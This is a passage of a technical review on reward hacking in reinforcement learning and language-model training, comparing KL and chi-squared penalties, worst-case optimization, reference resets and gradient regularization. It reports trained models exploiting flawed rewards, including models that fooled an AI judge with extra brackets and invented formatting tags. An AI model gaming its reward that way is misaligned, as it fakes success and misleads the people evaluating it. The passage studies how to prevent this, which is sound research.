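- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones.
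- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy favours saving money on insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health. The base policy imitates an established insulin controller.
- **RLHF.** A language model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on the scores of a 70-million-parameter reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the "true" reward.
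- **Tomatoes.** A robot in a small grid world waters plants. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The base policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

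| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
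| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up performing far worse than its base policy. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, training started from the base policy, so a trusted starting point was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

The difference between penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy is clearest in the glucose task. No penalty on actions, at any strength, improved on the base policy. An agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, so a penalty toward a fixed base can prevent a collapse but still miss most of the possible improvement.

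The difference between chi-squared and KL is smaller and less consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties on states alone. In the pandemic task, a state-only KL penalty gave the best result of all, −10.24. In the traffic task, the state-only chi-squared penalty barely improved on the base policy.

In the RLHF task, the main advantage of the chi-squared penalty was that it worked over a wider range of strengths. It improved on the base policy at five of nine settings, covering a hundredfold range of λ, but the KL penalty did so at only two. Even at the best KL setting, one of the five runs resulted in reward hacking. A language model acting as judge preferred that run's answers to the base model's only 12% of the time, while all five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons.

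These results use the best penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they could measure the true reward. In the traffic task, making the KL penalty on actions 2.5 times weaker than its best value lowered the true reward from −1.33 to −45.72. A designer who does not know the true reward could easily choose a penalty that is too weak.

### Optimizing against the worst reward

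The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is not enough to determine the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) therefore considers every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. The agent maximizes the lowest average reward it could receive under any of them.

Let $g$ be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base, in standard deviations. If every candidate for the true reward has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the base, the worst case has a simple form:

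$$\max_\pi\;\;\kappa\,g(\pi)-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})-g(\pi)^2}.$$

The first term is the gain the correlation guarantees. The quantity under the last square root measures how far the policy has moved from the base in ways the proxy gain does not account for, and the worst reward penalizes exactly these departures.

This expression is also a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, and it is tighter than the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. In the two-state example, it guarantees an improvement of 0.29 for always taking the right action, while their bound guarantees 0.24. For always taking $x$, it gives a loss of 1.485, which is the actual loss.

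A second version of the method, linear max-min, assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards and shows which features could be exploited in the worst case.

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments and compared their methods with ORPO. They also tested a version of ORPO with a more thoroughly trained discriminator. The upper part of the table gives the true reward, and the lower part gives the estimated worst-case reward in standard deviations, with the base policy at zero. The traffic scale differs from the one in the previous table.

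| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |
| *Worst case:* ORPO | −19,600 | −5,310,000 | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
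| *Worst case:* max-min | −268 | −63 | −1.71 | −1.37 | −0.10 |

ORPO had a higher true reward than max-min in three of the five environments. This comparison favours ORPO, because Liu and colleagues chose its penalty strength by true reward but chose $\kappa$ for max-min by worst-case reward. In the pandemic task, ORPO ended below the base policy, unlike in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues.

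Max-min had a much better worst case than ORPO in most environments, but its worst-case reward was still negative in all five. Copying the base policy would have scored zero on the same objective. The trained policies therefore did not reach the optimum, and the bound does not guarantee that any of them improves on the base policy. In practice they did improve on it, because the true rewards were less unfavorable than the worst case.

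The results also depended heavily on $\kappa$. Liu and colleagues report nine values in each of four environments, and max-min improved on the base policy's true reward in only 13 of these 36 settings. At $\kappa$ = 0.1, max-min fell below the base in all four environments, even though a low value should be safe because the objective favours copying the base as $\kappa$ approaches zero. The likely cause is a failure of optimization or of the discriminator, since the base policy was available as a better solution.

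Linear max-min's positive worst-case guarantee depended on knowing the true reward's features, which designers don't know when a cost is hidden. When the worst-case reward could use only the proxy's features, the worst-case scores were 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, both better than the base policy. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the worst-case reward could instead use the true reward's features, including the political cost missing from the pandemic proxy.

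### Where the base policy never goes

Both bounds require that the agent take only actions that the base policy has a nonzero probability of taking in the same state. The correlation is measured only over the base policy's behavior, so the true reward for other behavior can be arbitrarily bad without changing $\kappa$.

The two-state example shows that a high correlation can be misleading. If the base policy never takes $x$, the proxy and the true reward agree on everything it does, so $\kappa$ is 1. The recommended penalty strength, $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, is then zero. Without a penalty, an agent that maximizes the proxy always takes $x$, and neither bound applies to it.

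A nonzero but tiny base probability causes nearly the same problem in practice. If the base takes $x$ once in a million steps and the designers estimate the correlation from 10,000 steps, they will almost certainly never see $x$. Their estimate will be 1, so they will again set the penalty to zero. The theorem still holds for the true correlation, which the designers do not know.

The experiments provide some evidence that agents leave the base policy's range. In the tomato task, Liu and colleagues counted how often each agent took an action they had not seen the base policy take in that state. ORPO did so on about 1 step in 4,000 and max-min on about 1 in 100,000. They excluded these steps from the worst-case scores above. If each such step could result in a loss of a million standard deviations, the worst case would be about −252 for ORPO and −11 for max-min.

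Training the discriminator longer reduced such steps in the traffic and tomato tasks, but raised the training time for the glucose task from about 7 hours to 37. The discriminator detected no unvisited states or actions in the pandemic and glucose tasks, though Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them.

All of these base policies were also reasonably good, and the proxies were informative under them. The experiments show that, under those conditions, staying near a fixed base can prevent large losses and often improve the true reward. They did not vary the quality of the base or test rare disasters, which could fail to show up in an average over five runs.

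### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a fixed base policy with an optimized prior on the same flawed reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest, since it compares periodic resets with a fixed reference, but a reset reference still depends on the prompt, so this doesn't test a mutual-information cost.

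A direct test would train two agents with the same proxy, optimizer and starting policy, one with a KL penalty toward the fixed base and the other with a penalty toward its own marginal. The same β can produce very different amounts of optimization in the two agents, so researchers would need to compare them over a range of β and at equal proxy reward, and record mutual information and drift separately.

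The test should include different kinds of exploit, because the theory predicts opposite results for them. In the two-state example at β = 1, the fixed base raises the true reward from 0.485 to 0.66, while an optimized prior lowers it to −1. At the same β, the optimized prior does better than the fixed base against the earlier eight exploits, which each work in only one state. Researchers would also have to vary how often the base policy takes each exploit, including cases where it never does.

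## How language-model training chooses its reference

In reinforcement learning, some language-model developers keep one frozen model as the reference throughout training, some replace the reference as training proceeds, and some use no reference.

Many recipes from 2025 and 2026 build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Some versions also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

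GRPO compares the current policy with the policy that generated the current batch of answers and with the reference policy in the KL penalty. The first comparison is used for clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set factor since the batch was generated, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. This keeps training stable by limiting each update, but the policy used for comparison changes with every batch, so only a penalty toward a frozen reference limits the total departure from a trusted policy.

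### References in published recipes

*ReviewGuard* (2026), a training recipe for a peer-review assistant, first fine-tunes an expert model, then freezes it as the reference and penalizes departures from it with a KL coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. This coefficient is 1/β, so β is 10. If rewards span a range of 1 and training reaches the optimum, no answer becomes more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the expert model. The conversion is rough when GRPO rescales the rewards. The bound is also relative to the expert model, which may do things that the people it imitates never would.

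The Chinese company DeepSeek instead reset the reference while training its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the KL coefficient is 0.001, and the latest policy becomes the reference every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods. If each period had reached its optimum, the result would match a single period with a coefficient of about 0.00004 toward the original model. Even one period could multiply an outcome's probability by up to about $e^{1000}$, so an outcome with a probability of $10^{-434}$ could become certain.

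R1-Zero's first reference was a pre-trained model without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. It guarded against reward hacking mainly through its choice of rewards and how long it trained on them. It scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because learned reward models are easy to exploit in long runs. R1 needed learned rewards for general tasks, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

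DeepSeek varied the penalty by domain for a later model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. This fits the theory, because the reward has fewer errors to exploit when a program can check the answer, and a penalty may then mostly slow learning.

Other developers drop the KL term. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the policy and the reference would not both fit in the memory of the developers' two GPUs, though training still used clipping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also omit the penalty, whereas Kimi K2 keeps it. They attribute the omission to wanting models to move further from the base, and say Kimi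 K2 keeps the penalty for stability.

Another option is a moving average of the policy's parameters. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, a 2023 method called Elastic Resets replaces the policy with this average at regular intervals, then restarts the average from the initial model. This pulls the policy part of the way back toward the initial model, but averaging parameters does not cap the probability of any particular answer.

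#### Teachers as the reference

DeepSeek used KL divergence differently in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, then combined them by training one student to minimize

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This replaced the stage in which the previous model had trained on a mixture of reinforcement learning tasks.

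If the weights add up to one, the student's best policy is proportional to the product of the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of that specialist's weight. For example, if two equally weighted specialists use an exploit 50% and 1% of the time, the student uses it about 9% of the time. DeepSeek, however, intends the student to learn from the specialist relevant to each task. If that specialist uses the exploit half the time, a student that matches it perfectly will too. Staying close to the teachers therefore protects against a hidden harm only if the teachers avoid causing it.

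### Why a limit on each update is not an anchor

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the clearest example of a stability penalty. Its GRPO baseline trained from scratch and had no earlier model to use as a reference, so the researchers penalized divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks where the reward came only at the end, and its error rose during training. The penalty kept the policy close to the data used to compute its advantages. The reference was not a trusted policy, and it changed with each batch.

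*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses exact updates in which the KL penalty always points to the previous policy. After $t$ updates, the gap between the average reward and the highest possible reward satisfies

$$J^*-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log(1/p_0(x))\big]}{\eta t}.$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives a highest-scoring answer to prompt $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size, which plays the role of β in each update. As with the Blahut–Arimoto bound, the original model affects how long the process takes but not its final result.

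Suppose the highest-scoring answer is an exploit that the original model produces with probability one in a million, and every other answer scores at least 0.1 less. With $\eta=1$, the gap after 1,000 updates is at most 0.014, so the policy must use the exploit at least 86% of the time.

A method can combine a limit on each update with a lasting anchor. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has one KL penalty toward a fixed reference $\mu$ and another toward the previous policy. Its update takes the form

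$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\mu^{\alpha\eta}\,\pi_t^{\,1-\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta Q},$$

where $Q$ estimates future reward and $\alpha$ is the coefficient of the fixed penalty. In a one-step problem, $Q$ is just the reward. If training starts from $\mu$, repeated updates then converge to $\mu$ times $e^{r/\alpha}$, which is the usual solution for a fixed base with β = 1/α. The table applies this to the earlier two-state example, with α = 1 and η = 0.5.

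| Updates | Exploit $x$, penalty toward previous policy only | Exploit $x$, both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 19% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 75% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 3.9% |

Clipping without a KL penalty gives no lasting protection either. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, a token could become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect. Even if clipping were a strict cap, a token could go from one in a million to near certainty in six batches. With a stricter factor of 1.2, this would take 76 batches, still far fewer than the 650 that R1-Zero's training generated.

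DeepSeek-V3.2 adds another stability rule, which excludes an answer from the update if the answer has a negative advantage and the policy has already moved too far from the one that generated it. A successful exploit has a positive advantage, so this rule does not exclude it.

### When the penalty measures the wrong direction

Even with a frozen reference, a penalty may not limit what its formula suggests. Developers cannot sum over every possible answer, so they estimate the KL divergence from samples. The R1 recipe uses

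$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1.$$

The average of this expression under the current policy is the correct KL divergence. Its gradient can still be wrong, because changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. If the calculation ignores this, and the samples come from the current policy, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}\right)\nabla\log\pi\right]=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

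This is the divergence of the reference from the policy, which has the same weakness here as in imitation training.

For example, raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 41% takes 5 nats in the usual direction but only 0.53 in the reverse direction. If the reference probability is one in a trillion, reaching 41% takes 10.7 nats in the usual direction and still 0.53 in the reverse direction. Making the reference safer therefore adds almost no protection in the reverse direction.

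DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the gradient by weighting each sample by its current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. The stated reason is stability, since the uncorrected estimate can give enormous weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current model than under the reference, which makes the updates noisy.

The choice also affects performance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics for 150 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Every version with an unbiased gradient was more accurate than the version with the uncorrected estimate in the loss. The tests did not measure how much the correction reduces rare harms.

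### Penalizing the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in an answer greatly changes its score. If the true reward varies smoothly, such peaks are errors. They therefore penalize the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters, which steers training toward flatter regions.

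The method applies the penalty by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and calculating it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so for language models the evidence is experimental.

#### Resetting the reference

The same researchers first tested reference resets on summarizing online posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled the answers used to train smaller reward models and supplied the true reward. The table gives the percentage of summaries that it scored higher than a human-written one.

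| Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Despite the equivalence in exact theory, neither any weaker fixed penalty nor one that weakened on the same schedule matched the resets for the smaller Pythia model. Between resets, the gradient first rose sharply, then shrank after the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the learned reward became more accurate on the policy's own answers. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that long periods between resets lead training to flatter regions, from which the next period can start with a better reward signal.

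This is good evidence that a moving reference can outperform a fixed one when the reward is imperfect. But it does not replace the bound that a fixed reference provides, because longer training happened to avoid the exploits in these experiments.

#### Results on reward hacking

The researchers then compared the methods on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and on school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged the mathematics answers, and the researchers measured true accuracy separately. All figures are percentages.

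| Method | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL, fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL, reset reference | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

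On the general instructions, resetting the reference had no consistent advantage over keeping it fixed. In the mathematics task, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. Models trained without a penalty learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. A fixed reference prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization performed even better.

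When the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed rule that checked the answer, the smaller model's accuracy was 52.1% without a penalty, 44.2% with a KL penalty and 56.2% with gradient regularization. The KL penalty made almost no difference for the larger model. So a fixed reference could reduce accuracy when the reward was reliable, even though it had helped against an exploitable judge.

The comparison may understate what a KL penalty can do. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength in the mathematics experiments, and they put the penalty in the loss, where a common estimate of the KL divergence has a biased gradient.

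Gradient regularization also provides no bound on hidden costs. As they acknowledge, it may favour a flat region where the proxy reward is wrong. In the two-state example, a softmax policy that always chooses $x$ is in such a region. The gradient there is zero, so the method adds no penalty.

### Preference optimization with a learnable prior

The most explicit use of mutual information in language-model training is in Tutunov and colleagues' version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which has a learnable prior. DPO assumes that people prefer an answer $y_w$ to an answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability.

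The exponential formula can be rearranged to express the reward through the policy and a prior $\zeta$:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\zeta(y)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss for each pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\zeta(y_w)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right).$$

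To recover eight existing methods, Tutunov and colleagues insert the following priors for $\zeta$.

| Method | What determines the prior | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen original model | Never |
| R-DPO | Frozen model, with less weight on long answers | Never |
| DICE | Policy from the previous round | Between rounds |
| Entropy-controllable DPO | Frozen model and a power of the current policy | Continuously |
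| TDPO | Frozen model and its token-by-token divergence from the current policy | Continuously |
| TIS-DPO | Both models, with a weight for each token | Continuously |
| SparsePO | Both models, with learned masks over tokens | Continuously |
| SimPO | Current policy, answer length and which answer people preferred | Continuously |

All eight priors depend on the prompt, so none is a marginal distribution, and the methods do not provide the privacy or simplicity that a limit on mutual information does. DPO with a frozen reference model keeps the fixed-base objective, while DICE changes its reference model after every round.

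The five priors that contain the current policy also break the derivation, which holds the prior fixed while it finds the best policy. For example, entropy-controllable DPO has a prior proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\pi^{1-\eta}$, where η is an adjustable constant. Solving for the policy on both sides gives

$$\pi\;\propto\;\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\beta r}\big)^{1/\eta}.$$

At η = 0.5, this squares the odds between any two answers. In the two-state example at β = 1, the probability of $x$ falls from 3.9% to 0.3%. Above about β = 3.9, $x$ is already more likely than the right action, and squaring the odds makes it even more likely.

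SimPO has no separate reference model. Its prior is only a way to write its loss in the common form, so that prior doesn't limit how far the trained policy can move from a base policy.

#### A lower loss without a better policy

Tutunov and colleagues also propose to optimize the prior and the policy together. They correctly point out that the lowest loss with a free prior can never exceed the lowest loss with a fixed one. But the loss can fall just because the prior has moved toward the policy.

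Suppose β = 1 and the policy gives two answers equal probability. If the prior does too, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the prior instead gives the preferred answer 1% and the other 99%, the loss falls to 0.01, although the policy has not changed. Unless other constraints prevent it, minimizing this loss shifts the prior toward rejected answers. The mutual-information objective would instead set the prior to the policy's average. The paper has no experiments, so the joint method's behavior in practice is unknown.

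A true mutual-information penalty would penalize a chatbot for giving different answers to different prompts. The mutual information is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, if a model gives a different answer to each of 100,000 equally common prompts, and zero if it gives everyone the same flattering reply.

#### Ortega's sketch

Pedro Ortega's unfinished note *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, last edited in October 2024, outlines a more direct use of the algorithm. A language model generates texts, and a test accepts each one with probability $e^{\alpha(R-R^*)}$, where $R$ is its reward and $R^*$ is the highest possible reward. A smaller α makes acceptance more likely. The model then trains on the accepted texts and becomes the prior for the next round.

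Ortega aims to approach a policy with a larger target β in small steps, without generating huge numbers of texts that fail the test. With exact training, each round adds α to the effective β, so stopping after β/α rounds would give the intended policy relative to the original model.

The note proposes stopping training instead when every sample in a round would also pass the test at the target β. Suppose there are three possible texts, with the same base probabilities and rewards as $x$, the right action and the wrong action in one state of the earlier example. With a target of β = 1, 100 samples per round and α = 0.1, training would almost always continue until $x$ made up more than 90% of the samples, whereas the intended policy chooses $x$ 3.9% of the time.

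This part of the note has no prompts, so it doesn't involve mutual information. The exact algorithm would eventually put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Ortega observes that the procedure would bias a model that has to respond to prompts. The note breaks off there, with the mutual-information term left blank, so it doesn't provide a tested method or evidence that an optimized prior is safe.

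### Earlier safety training and readable reasoning

A KL penalty toward an aligned model could also preserve behaviour that the new reward does not measure, such as refusing dangerous requests. Suppose the reference refuses such a request 99% of the time, and complying earns 0.01 more reward than refusing. The optimal policy then complies 1.1% of the time with a KL coefficient of 0.1, but 99.6% of the time with a coefficient of 0.001.

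The penalty also applies only to prompts used in training. If a run uses only mathematics problems, the penalty never compares the two models' answers to dangerous requests. The trained model may still refuse those requests because it has changed little overall, but no bound guarantees that it will.

A weak KL penalty did not keep the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero readable, and the model often mixed languages. The penalty's reference was not a good model of readable reasoning to begin with, and it changed every 400 steps. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

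DeepSeek took a similar approach to safety. It trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used it to score both the reasoning and the final answer for harm. This reward can correct faults the reference already has, which a KL penalty cannot do, but it covers only the harms the reward model detects.

DeepSeek found another way to keep the language consistent while training DeepSeek-V3.2. The model samples only from the more likely tokens when it generates text, and DeepSeek applied the same restriction when updating the model. The excluded tokens depend on the policy that generated the batch, so the restriction changes as the model trains and does not keep the model close to its original version.

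None of these cases isolates the effect of the KL penalty. Between R1-Zero and R1, DeepSeek changed the starting data, the rewards and the number of training stages. Aryabhata 2 was trained without the KL term but also with four other changes to GRPO, and DeepSeek replaced an entire training stage for V4. A model that performs well without a fixed reference may do so because of a better reward, more data or early stopping. Removing the reference could also do harm that the benchmarks do not measure.
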